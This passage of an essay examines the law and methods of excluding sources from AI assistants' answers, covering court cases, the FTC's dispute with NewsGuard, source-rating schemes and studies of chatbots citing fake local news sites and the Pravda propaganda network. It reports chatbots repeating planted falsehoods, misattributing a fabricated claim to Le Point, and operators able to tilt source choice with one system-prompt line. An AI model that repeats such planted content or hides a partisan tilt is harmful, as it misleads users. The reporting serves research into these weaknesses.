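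In 2024 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the government speech doctrine did not apply in a case about an Iowa law that requires books in public school libraries to be "age-appropriate". The seven Fifth Circuit judges replied that the Eighth Circuit had looked for the government's message in the words of the books, when the message lies in the selection. Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies to Public Library Book* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the two rulings as a direct conflict. The conflict is narrower than that, because one case concerned schools and the other a public library, and only seven of the 17 Fifth Circuit judges adopted the government speech argument.

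The Supreme Court refused to hear the Llano County case on 8 December 2025, leaving the Fifth Circuit's decision in place without ruling on who was right (SCOTUSblog, *Little v. Llano County*, 2025). That decision binds federal courts in the circuit's three states, but the question remains open in much of the country.

In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required libraries that took federal money for internet access to block obscene or otherwise illegal images. Four justices compared choosing web material to choosing books and thought libraries needed broad discretion in both. Two others agreed with the result, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to switch the filter off. Users of an AI assistant generally have no such option if the company has blocked a site.

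### Private companies

An AI company has more legal freedom to exclude sources than a county library. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York writers and video producers who supported democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu. They alleged that it hid their work from users in the United States at the Chinese government's request. Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal district court in New York, assumed for the sake of argument that the allegation was true and still dismissed the case.

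Furman reasoned that a newspaper may decide which articles to print, and that a search engine makes a similar editorial judgement when it favours certain political material. Using an algorithm to do the sorting made no difference, because people had designed it for that purpose. The plaintiffs could still publish their work, and readers could find it through other search engines. Making Baidu pay damages for its choice would have punished it for its own speech.

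A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court gave the idea stronger support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, mainly because their legislators believed the platforms were suppressing conservatives. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't looked at everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform's curated feed is a form of expression, and that a state can't override the platform's choices just to get a balance of views it prefers. The Fifth Circuit quoted the majority's statement that choosing what to include in or exclude from a compilation "is expressive activity of its own".

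Judge Duncan used *Moody* to defend Llano County, but the comparison has limits. A company that favours one side of a debate is taking part in it, whereas a county that does so is using public money and authority. The county's residents also can't switch to a competing county library as easily as they can try another search engine.

Neither case settles how the law treats AI answers. In *Moody*, the majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI model decide what to remove.

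Whether an exclusion counts as the company's speech may depend on how the assistant excludes the source. A blocklist that employees write by hand looks much like an editor's decision. A program that Claude writes to filter the results of a single search is harder to classify, because no employee chose the test it applies. A court might still treat the result as the company's speech, since the company trained the model and decided to let it filter. An assistant also writes its own sentences instead of displaying other people's posts, which may strengthen the company's claim to be speaking but may also make the company more liable for defamation.

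A company's right to choose its sources doesn't protect it from all legal claims. If it advertised its searches as politically neutral while secretly blocking one side, customers or regulators might have a claim for deception, based on the false advertising rather than the blocking. European Union law goes further and requires large platforms to explain how they rank material, but American companies have no general duty to do so.

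A lawful exclusion may still be viewpoint suppression. If the allegations against Baidu were true, it hid writing because the writing favoured democracy, and would not have hidden similar writing in praise of the Chinese government. Such a rule fails two tests, since it can't be stated without naming an opinion and it doesn't treat both sides alike. Furman held that a court couldn't punish Baidu for being unfair in this way, but he didn't find that Baidu had been fair. If a company answers a complaint about a blocked source only by saying the block is legal, it hasn't yet given a reason for the block.

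### Governments pressing companies

Some governments order exclusions openly, as the European Union did with the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik and China does through its filtering laws. American officials have less power to order them, but they can seek them through threats, investigations and contracts.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce a private business into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the gun rights group. But readers may struggle to bring such a case. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, the Court dismissed claims that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that they had the right to sue. Listeners need a "concrete, specific connection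 to the speaker", according to a passage that the Fifth Circuit quotes. Someone who has never heard of a source because an assistant leaves it out would have trouble showing that connection.

The NewsGuard dispute involves pressure in the other direction, against a company that helps others avoid sources. NewsGuard rates the reliability of more than 35,000 publishers against published criteria and sells its ratings to advertisers and others. In a November 2024 letter to technology companies, Brendan Carr, who went on to chair the Federal Communications Commission, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". The same month Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused it on X of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports both statements in *FTC demands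 records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in January 2025. In May the agency demanded NewsGuard's records since 2018, including those on its methods, customers and communications. In June it approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the merged company not make agreements to direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, GB News and others commented that the wording might be too weak. In September the FTC expanded the definition of such viewpoints to cover views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

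Ferguson's 2026 *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* sets out the government's case. An advertiser may refuse to buy space on a website, but competition law may forbid it to agree with competitors to do so. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers had used shared lists of "unsafe" publishers to coordinate, and it believed that a merger of two large agencies would make this easier. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of demands that were still outstanding. Ferguson saw no evidence that the inquiry had changed what NewsGuard published, and argued that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation. He said his earlier remarks stated enforcement priorities and were not signs of retaliation. Ferguson was not a neutral judge of NewsGuard's complaint, because it was partly about his own motives.

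NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the government is punishing it for its opinions about news outlets. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, represents it. By the time it sued, NewsGuard had handed over more than 41,000 pages. It put its legal costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which strongly favours NewsGuard, cites the company's estimate that it has less than 0.1% of the market for such services. NewsGuard also argues that the merger condition effectively prohibits Omnicom from using its ratings, although NewsGuard was never accused in court of breaking competition law.

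The FTC has a legitimate interest in stopping collusion. If rival agencies agreed to withhold advertising from a publisher, competition law could apply whether they objected to its politics or its inaccuracy. But the FTC could have prohibited the agencies from coordinating without defining a judgement about accuracy as a political viewpoint. Its definition removes the distinction between quality control and viewpoint suppression, because a rating that marks down a site for inventing quotations falls into the same category as one that marks it down for opposing immigration.

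Ferguson's supporters could reply that raters use "misinformation" as loosely as Fiske's librarians used "suitable". That is a good reason to check ratings for political bias, but not to assume every accuracy rating is political.

In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. Under the settlement, they may not direct clients' money on the basis of such judgements unless a client explicitly asks them to. The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse by cutting it off from more customers.

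Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the suit continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to a NewsGuard lawyer quoted by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed. By early October the case had reached oral argument before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, where judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

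The liberal watchdog Media Matters, another target of the same investigation, had done better. In August 2025 it persuaded a judge that the FTC's demand for its records probably violated the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 to leave the judge's order blocking the demand in place, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. One difference is that Media Matters could point to a particular article that it said had provoked the FTC, while NewsGuard's complaint concerned its ratings and reporting as a whole.

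The government can also influence AI companies as a customer. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documentation about their models.

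Supporters can argue that a government is entitled to specify what it buys, and that officials shouldn't rely on a tool that distorts facts for political reasons. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. It also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

Critics can point out that the order's definition of neutrality is not itself neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. A company that sells the same model to everyone might also adjust it for all its customers to keep its federal contracts. The exception for judgements that users can see may matter most for source selection. A hidden blocklist of one party's websites would probably break the neutrality principle, but the same list might be acceptable if the company showed it to users.

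## Judging whether a source is reliable enough

An AI company that claims to exclude sources for inaccuracy rather than politics needs a way of judging accuracy that people on both political sides can check. Nobody can verify everything a website has published, so raters check some of its claims and look for habits that tend to go with accuracy, such as correcting mistakes. They also have to decide how poor a site's record must be to exclude it.

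### Criteria and the evidence they need

| Criterion | Evidence against a source | Where the rater's own bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Record of accuracy | Specific false claims on important matters, with proof that they are false | Choosing which claims to check |
| Corrections | Serious errors that the publisher knew about and left standing | Deciding which errors are serious |
| Named authors and owners | No names, or invented ones | Assuming that anonymous writers act in bad faith |
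| Original reporting | Copied text, and an original that the assistant could read instead | Dismissing small outlets as copyists |
| Currency | A date, and newer information that changes the answer | Calling an old finding outdated because it is unwelcome |
| Retraction | A notice from the publisher withdrawing the work | Very little, once the notice exists |

A false claim is direct evidence that a source gets things wrong. Anonymity is much weaker evidence, because scammers and dissidents both have reasons to hide who they are. Copying doesn't make a text false, but it is a good reason to read the original instead. Outdated information and retractions usually concern a single document. A journal that withdraws a faulty study has corrected an error, so blocking the whole journal for it would punish the journal for doing what raters want.

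Even the record of accuracy can mislead if a rater checks one side more thoroughly. Suppose a tenants' union and a landlords' association each get one article in 25 wrong. A rater who checks 50 of the union's articles and five of the association's should expect to find two errors from the union and probably none from the association. Comparing those counts would be unfair to the union, even though its errors are real, because both groups make errors at the same rate.

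Libraries use some of the same criteria. The sample policy for public libraries in the American Library Association's *Selection Criteria* includes authority, currency, objectivity and the author's reputation. Currency is fairly easy to check. Objectivity is harder, since readers tend to see their own opinions as neutral, and reputation depends on whose praise the librarian respects. The policy also lists criteria unrelated to accuracy, such as a work's importance as a document of its times. A book can qualify by meeting just one criterion. This rule suits a librarian choosing what to buy, but it doesn't establish when a source is bad enough for an AI company to block.

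### NewsGuard's points

NewsGuard, the rating company that sued the Federal Trade Commission, turns criteria of this kind into a score out of 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, gives these weights:

| What a site must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
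| Correct errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handle the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Label advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveal who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Name its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none. It admits that this makes some scores less precise, but thinks people rating thousands of sites couldn't award partial points consistently. It calls a site that scores below 60 unreliable. Satire sites, and platforms that mostly carry unvetted user posts, get a description instead of a score.

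NewsGuard's analysts are trained journalists. If they think a site may fail a criterion, they ask the publisher for comment before they publish the rating. Senior editors and both chief executives review the rating, and NewsGuard publishes its reasons with examples and any reply from the publisher. To pass the corrections criterion, a site must generally publish at least one correction a year, and corrections prompted only by NewsGuard's review don't count. Analysts also check factual claims in opinion pieces, but NewsGuard says they don't mark a site down for the opinion. An advocacy group that is open about its mission can automatically receive the points for separating news from opinion.

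Anyone can look for a corrections notice, but the criterion worth the most points requires more judgement. An analyst has to decide whether false content is "significant" or an omission "egregiously misleading". Two honest analysts could disagree about an article on rent control that cites three studies and leaves out a fourth.

The total can also hide whether a site publishes falsehoods, which is what an AI company most needs to know. A site that fails both of the heaviest criteria loses 40 points but can still score 60 and avoid the "unreliable" label. Another site could publish no serious falsehoods, report responsibly and write honest headlines, but score only 50 because it fails the other six criteria. A filter that excludes sites scoring below 60 would keep the site with the falsehoods and exclude the accurate one. A site with falsehoods may rarely score as high as 60, since it loses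 another 12.5 points if it leaves them uncorrected. But a company concerned about false claims should look at the separate criteria as well as the total.

NewsGuard acknowledges that it unfairly gives a score of 95 instead of 100 to a professional news site that withholds its reporters' names because they could face reprisals. This does little harm unless a company sets its minimum score very high.

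A fixed threshold also makes small changes matter too much. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, found that the ratings had been fairly stable since 2022 but warned against dividing sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy. Some very large sites, including the American site Breitbart and the German tabloid Bild, score close to the threshold of 60 and can change class when NewsGuard rates them again. NewsGuard used to mark scores below the threshold red and those above it green, but its *Note to Users* explains that it now shows the exact score.

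### Wikipedia's classes

The English Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources they have repeatedly argued about, known as the perennial sources list. They sort these sources into categories instead of publishing scores. A source may be generally reliable, generally unreliable, or in between if editors disagree or special considerations apply. Below these are deprecated sources, which editors should almost never cite for facts, and blacklisted sources, which the software stops editors from linking to.

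Editors assign the classes in public discussions. On 4 September 2021, one of them asked Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard about NewsBlaze, a news site that Wikipedia's articles then cited 348 times. He offered four options, from generally reliable to deprecated, and chose deprecation himself. The editors deprecated it on 16 September. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism. Outsiders can read the arguments in both discussions, though they may not know who the editors are or why they took part.

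According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, an editor who tries to cite a deprecated source usually sees a warning but can continue. If the editor is new or unregistered, a program typically removes the link. Blacklisting is a separate measure, used mainly against spam. Breitbart is both deprecated and blacklisted. Wikipedia's perennial sources list gives "persistent abuse" as the reason for blacklisting it, and separately states that it has published falsehoods and conspiracy theories as fact. Counting blacklisted sites to measure how editors judge accuracy therefore confuses decisions about abuse with decisions about reliability.

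Editors can still use deprecated sources for some purposes. They can't cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, for facts, but they can cite it for its own opinions. An assistant with the site on its blocklist can't use it for either.

Wikipedia doesn't let an editor defend a source by pointing out that equally bad ones remain off its list, which seems to conflict with equal treatment. Editors reason that the same sourcing guideline applies to every source, listed or not, and that the list only saves them from repeating old arguments. This works on Wikipedia because a person can still reject an unlisted source. An AI company that used the list as a blocklist would exclude the sources editors had argued about and admit equally bad ones that nobody had discussed.

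### Google's human raters

Google employs more than 10,000 people worldwide, by its own count, to judge search results, but doesn't let them decide where a page ranks. Under Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), no single rating can move a page up or down. Google uses the ratings to measure how well its search engine works, and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google repeated that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

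Raters start with the purpose of a page. An opinion page that serves its purpose well can be as good as an encyclopedia entry. They then consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Google (2022) added experience because someone who has used a piece of software may review it better than an expert who hasn't. Advice on tax returns, however, calls for expertise. Trust matters most. Bruce Clay's *The Complete Guide to the Basics of Google’s E-E-A-T* quotes Google's example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy however skilled the scammer is.

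The more harm a source's errors could do, the more reliable it needs to be. An earlier version of the guidelines, quoted by SEO Site Checkup, warned that even mild inaccuracies could make a page untrustworthy on subjects that affect people's health or money. An AI company could likewise hold a page about drug doses to a higher standard than one about film trivia.

Google tells raters to set aside their political and religious views, but also to represent the cultural standards of the place where they work. These instructions can conflict where most people share an opinion, much as Asheim feared when librarians deferred to community custom. Because no rater controls any page, one person's prejudice does little damage. A prejudice that most raters shared could still influence the search engine, since Google uses their ratings to improve it.

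### How far raters agree

Organisations that rate news sites mostly agree fairly well about which sites are better than others, which suggests that the ratings are not only the opinions of whoever produced them. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and a group of professional fact-checkers. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

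The sets of ratings agreed less about where to draw a line. After the researchers put every set on a scale from 0 to 1, the Chicago Tribune's rating was 0.92 from NewsGuard and 0.58 from the fact-checkers. HuffPost's was 0.83 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.52 from the fact-checkers. A cut-off of 0.6 would exclude both outlets based on the fact-checkers' ratings but keep them based on the other two ratings. The scales measure somewhat different things, so a company can't use a threshold designed for one scale on another.

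Language models can also rate sources, and an assistant may do so whenever it chooses between search results. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) write that leaked system prompts suggest AI companies tell their models to consider credibility, though the companies haven't confirmed this. Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model didn't know the site. They compared the answers with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled.

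On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts'. Within each company's range, larger models declined to rate sites more often, and smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

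Yang and Menczer measured the models' political bias on 2,683 sites whose audiences leaned towards one American party, by subtracting the experts' rating of each site from the model's. The abstract reports a liberal bias in all nine models, but in the detailed results it was statistically significant in only seven. When the researchers told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. An operator could therefore tilt an assistant's choice of sources with one sentence in the system prompt, without blocking any sites. When the models were told to identify as political independents, five showed no significant bias, and the other four showed a weaker liberal bias than when they identified as Democrats.

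These models date from 2024 and were given only a web address. A current assistant that reads the page might judge the source better, so the exact figures may no longer apply. The study also uses the experts as the standard, so it shows that most of the models were more generous to left-leaning sites than the experts were, but it can't show whether the experts were fair.

### The charge that raters lean left

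In April 2026 the Media Research Center, a conservative American group, accused Google of blocking right-leaning media in Gemini. Its researchers had asked Gemini whether it judged a source's reliability more like AllSides, which rates only bias, or Ad Fontes, which also rates reliability. Gemini named Ad Fontes, along with Wikipedia's list and several fact-checking organisations. The group argued that all of these favour the left. By its count, Wikipedia's editors rated 84% of left-leaning outlets generally reliable, but rated Fox News, the New York Post and The Federalist generally unreliable. It also calculated that Ad Fontes gave left-leaning outlets an average reliability score of 64%, compared with 32% for right-leaning ones.

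Gemini's answer is poor evidence of how Gemini chooses sources, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match the search system's actual rules. One reply can't establish that Google blocked anything. The figures about Wikipedia and Ad Fontes are more useful because anyone can check them without asking a chatbot. They establish that the ratings are lopsided, but an honest rater would also produce lopsided ratings if more of the outlets on one side published falsehoods.

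Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna offer that explanation for NewsGuard, having examined its ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025) quotes the study's lead author, Jula Lühring, who thinks a built-in bias against conservative sources is unlikely and points instead to the large number of right-wing American sites that don't follow professional editorial practices. The team checked by hand and found that NewsGuard's database missed almost no high-traffic sites in the United States, Britain and Germany, and that the gaps didn't favour either side.

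That check counters the charge that NewsGuard singles out conservative sites when it chooses what to rate. It doesn't show that analysts grade them fairly, and Lühring explains the low scores using NewsGuard's own criteria. Lin and colleagues' finding is broader support, because the six sets that agreed used different criteria. The professional fact-checkers also gave low scores to some left-leaning sites, including Common Dreams (0.03) and Raw Story (0.10). But the two studies are not fully independent, since Jana Lasser worked on both and also led the team behind one of the six sets.

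Yang and Menczer describe a 2019 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which ordinary people's ratings of news sources followed their politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. If the experts were merely expressing left-wing preferences, a politically mixed group should have disagreed with them more.

None of this proves the raters are right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by every set of ratings would remain in their combined ratings. Raters may share a profession's assumptions or copy one another. Google, for instance, tells its raters to look at Wikipedia and independent ratings when researching a site's reputation, according to Ahrefs' *Google’s Quality Raters Guidelines Demystified for SEOs*. The nine language models agreed with one another much more than with the experts, probably because they had learned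 from similar text. Researchers who study AI systems often depend on the same few raters. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which compares models' views of news outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check, treats a match as agreement with one professional standard, not as the truth about an outlet.

Agreement among the organisations that rate sites makes it less likely that a rating reflects one organisation's whim. Finding out whether their shared judgement is correct requires checking the sites' claims against documents and data, preferably without knowing which site made each claim.

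### Why a good rater can still make many mistakes

Suppose an assistant's searches turn up 200 websites, of which 20 are unreliable, and a rater judges 90% of each kind correctly. The rater catches 18 of the 20 unreliable sites but also wrongly flags 18 of the 180 reliable ones. If the company blocks all 36 flagged sites, half of its exclusions are mistakes.

The result depends heavily on how common unreliable sites are. If 100 of the 200 were unreliable, the same rater would catch 90 and wrongly flag 10 reliable ones, so only a tenth of the exclusions would be mistakes. To judge a blocklist, a company therefore needs to know both the rater's accuracy and roughly what share of the sites in the unfiltered results are unreliable.

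A second rater can help if the two raters make their mistakes independently. If the company then blocks only the sites both raters flag, it will catch about 16 of the 20 unreliable sites and wrongly block about two reliable ones. A second rater will prevent few mistakes if both raters learned from the same sources and distrust the same good sites.

### Reliable for which question?

These calculations treat every site as either reliable or unreliable, but the same source can be good evidence for one question and bad evidence for another. A state broadcaster is an excellent source for what its government said about an air strike, but a poor one for how many civilians died, because a government at war has reasons to hide the number. The report would be stronger evidence if the broadcaster admitted something that embarrassed the government.

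NewsGuard may fail a government-owned outlet that accurately but uncritically repeats its government's false claims. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether the claims are true, but an assistant that excluded every such outlet would lose the best record of what the government claimed.

Wikipedia's editors often judge a source's reliability by topic. They consider the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on American hate groups. They have deprecated the British tabloid The Sun, though some editors think its sports reporting is reliable. They also judge sources by date, and consider the technology site CNET generally reliable for articles before October 2020 but generally unreliable since November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

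A source with an interest in the outcome can still be useful. A landlords' association is a good source on what landlords want and may have useful figures on repair costs. But its forecast of how rent control would affect the housing supply needs support from a source with less at stake.

### Whole sites, single pages and single claims

A rating for a whole site ignores most of these differences. Lin and colleagues point out that a highly rated newspaper can publish a slanted article, and that poorly rated sites often reprint accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. Researchers rate whole sites anyway because fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people publish each day.

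An assistant only needs to check the pages it reads for an answer, not the whole web. If there are 8, it can look at each one's date, sources and evidence, and compare its figures with the data it cites. It can also accept one claim from a page and reject another, for example by using an association's repair costs if they match official statistics but leaving out its forecast. This takes more time and computing than looking up a source's reliability score, and a page that cites convincing but worthless sources can mislead the assistant.

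A site's record is most useful when the assistant can't check a claim directly. If only one outlet reports that a minister is about to resign, the assistant may have nothing to check the report against. It then has to rely largely on how often that outlet's exclusive stories have turned out to be true, which a general reliability score may not measure.

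## Spam, fake news sites and propaganda networks

A publisher's record of accuracy is useful only if the publisher is who it appears to be. Some websites copy a real newspaper's name, invent a local newsroom or make one operator look like many separate publishers. This kind of deception is an AI company's best reason to exclude a site, because an investigator can prove it without taking a position on anything the site publishes.

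| Kind of site | What misleads the reader | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made filler | An invented author or expert | Leftover AI instructions, authors with no trace elsewhere |
| Copy of a real outlet | A borrowed name, logo or design | The web address, and whether the real outlet ran the story |
| Partisan site posing as a local newspaper | A campaign that looks like a newsroom | Who pays for it, and what else it covers |
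| Network that publishes in bulk | Many sites that look independent of one another | Common ownership, identical text |

One operation can combine several of these, for example by filling imitation local newspapers with machine-written articles.

### Machine-written pages

AI assistants already cite a good deal of AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for environmental questions.

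That figure measures who or what wrote the pages, not their accuracy. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that AI-written text isn't always poor, but they expect it to be worse on average, partly because reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. An AI company that excluded every AI-written page would lose about one in six of these sources, including accurate pages whose publishers disclose their use of AI. An invented author is a better reason to exclude a page than AI authorship.

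AI-written propaganda sometimes contains traces of the instructions used to produce it, such as a sentence beginning "As an expert in search algorithms". *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used a language model to look for these traces on 84 websites from an AI-driven influence campaign, and found at least one on 50 of them. Such a trace suggests that nobody read the article before publishing it. But the other 34 sites belonged to the same campaign, so the absence of traces is weak evidence that a site is legitimate.

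### What hoopla bought without choosing

Hoopla, a library lending service, withdrew Holocaust-denial books in 2022 and had trouble with AI-written books in 2025. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* explained that libraries can limit hoopla's ready-made catalogue only by setting a maximum price per loan, whereas OverDrive lets librarians choose individual titles.

A hoopla user who wanted advice on liver disease might borrow *Fatty Liver Diet Cookbook* by Magda Tangy. 404 Media found no trace of Tangy online, and a detection company rated the author's photograph 85% likely to be AI-generated.

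Within ten days of the story, hoopla told librarians that it had removed some publishers and authors of poor AI-written books, according to 404 Media. It had also removed nearly all summaries of other people's books. One publisher, IRB Media, went from hundreds of summaries to about a dozen.

Removing a cookbook with an invented author is quality control. The rule about summaries is cruder because it judges quality by format. It would remove a small publisher's careful study guide, while hoopla exempted the publisher of the well-known CliffsNotes series. Hoopla also reminded libraries that they could opt out of all books that publishers had tagged as AI-generated. A publisher that invents authors is unlikely to tag its books honestly, so the opt-out would mostly exclude books from honest publishers.

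*eBooks, Collection Development Policies & AI* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that the North Olympic Library System in Washington State revised its selection policy to cover AI-generated content. A librarian there doubted the quality of such content and also objected that AI models were trained on pirated books without payment to authors. The second concern may be a fair reason not to spend public money on a book, but it has no bearing on whether the book is accurate.

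Like a library that offers hoopla, an assistant that searches the open web draws on a collection that nobody chose title by title.

### Copies of real outlets

Impersonating a real outlet is the easiest deception to prove, because the outlet can say whether it published the story. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) cites a large-scale example, the Doppelganger operation, which set up more than 700 fake news sites that imitated the designs of legitimate media.

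TechBriefly (2025) describes a smaller case from Moldova. A fabricated report imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio to make Igor Grosu, the head of Moldova's parliament, appear to compare Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated the story as fact. Several cited other sites that had passed it on, so blocking the imitation alone would not have kept the story out of their answers.

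An assistant can also make an impersonation more convincing by repeating its false attribution. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI warned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Searching Le Point's own website would have been a better check than any reliability rating, since the magazine's good reputation made the fake convincing.

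### Campaigns that look like local newspapers

Other sites look like newspapers without copying a particular one. Journalists call them "pink slime", and Poynter's *pink slime* page describes them as low-effort websites that fill the space left by real local news. American parties use this disguise, and so does a Russian-linked network of fake local outlets. NewsGuard's Sadeghi (2024) found chatbots repeating that network's stories in a third of their answers.

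On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico of how chatbots use partisan American news sites before an election. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they gave seven chatbots prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites. In 7.7% of the answers, one of the sites was the only source named in the text. Only one answer told the reader that a cited site was partisan.

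Each chatbot gave only 24 answers. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 (29.2%). The analysts built their prompts around the twelve sites, so the overall citation rate of 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general. The absence of warnings is a firmer result, since 80 of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site didn't identify it as partisan.

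NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini and, according to Pew Research Center, is launching a news chatbot limited to sources it rates as reliable. Anyone can check the link counts by repeating the prompts, so the commercial interest matters more for the choice of sites and the decision to class them as partisan.

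The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing much more often. A rule that excluded all twelve sites would have treated both sides the same but removed about three times as many citations to left-leaning sites as to right-leaning ones.

A month later, NPR found a network whose owner nobody could identify. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional race cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose code describes it as "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan". All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann.

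It was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat, in a group of 37. The Democrats' congressional campaign committee denied any involvement. ChatGPT cited the ten sites in 19, or about half, of NPR's test answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting them, so a search company can evidently keep such pages out of its answers.

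A question about one candidate's plans for the cost of living is easy to exploit because few reporters have written about them, so sixteen articles can make up most of the search results.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is the best-studied network that publishes in bulk. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A year later it had about 150 sites in dozens of languages and was publishing some 10,000 articles a day. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, so researchers suspect that the network publishes mainly for search engines and AI models.

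NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Analysts asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither.

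The one-third figure became well known, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article that made a false claim. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, and the 56 answers were about 16% of those from the other eight.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower numbers in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network, nearly always in Copilot. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

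The two studies disagree more about how often chatbots repeat the claims than about how often they cite the network. Citations were half as common in the later study, but repetition was less than a sixth as common. Several differences in design could explain this:

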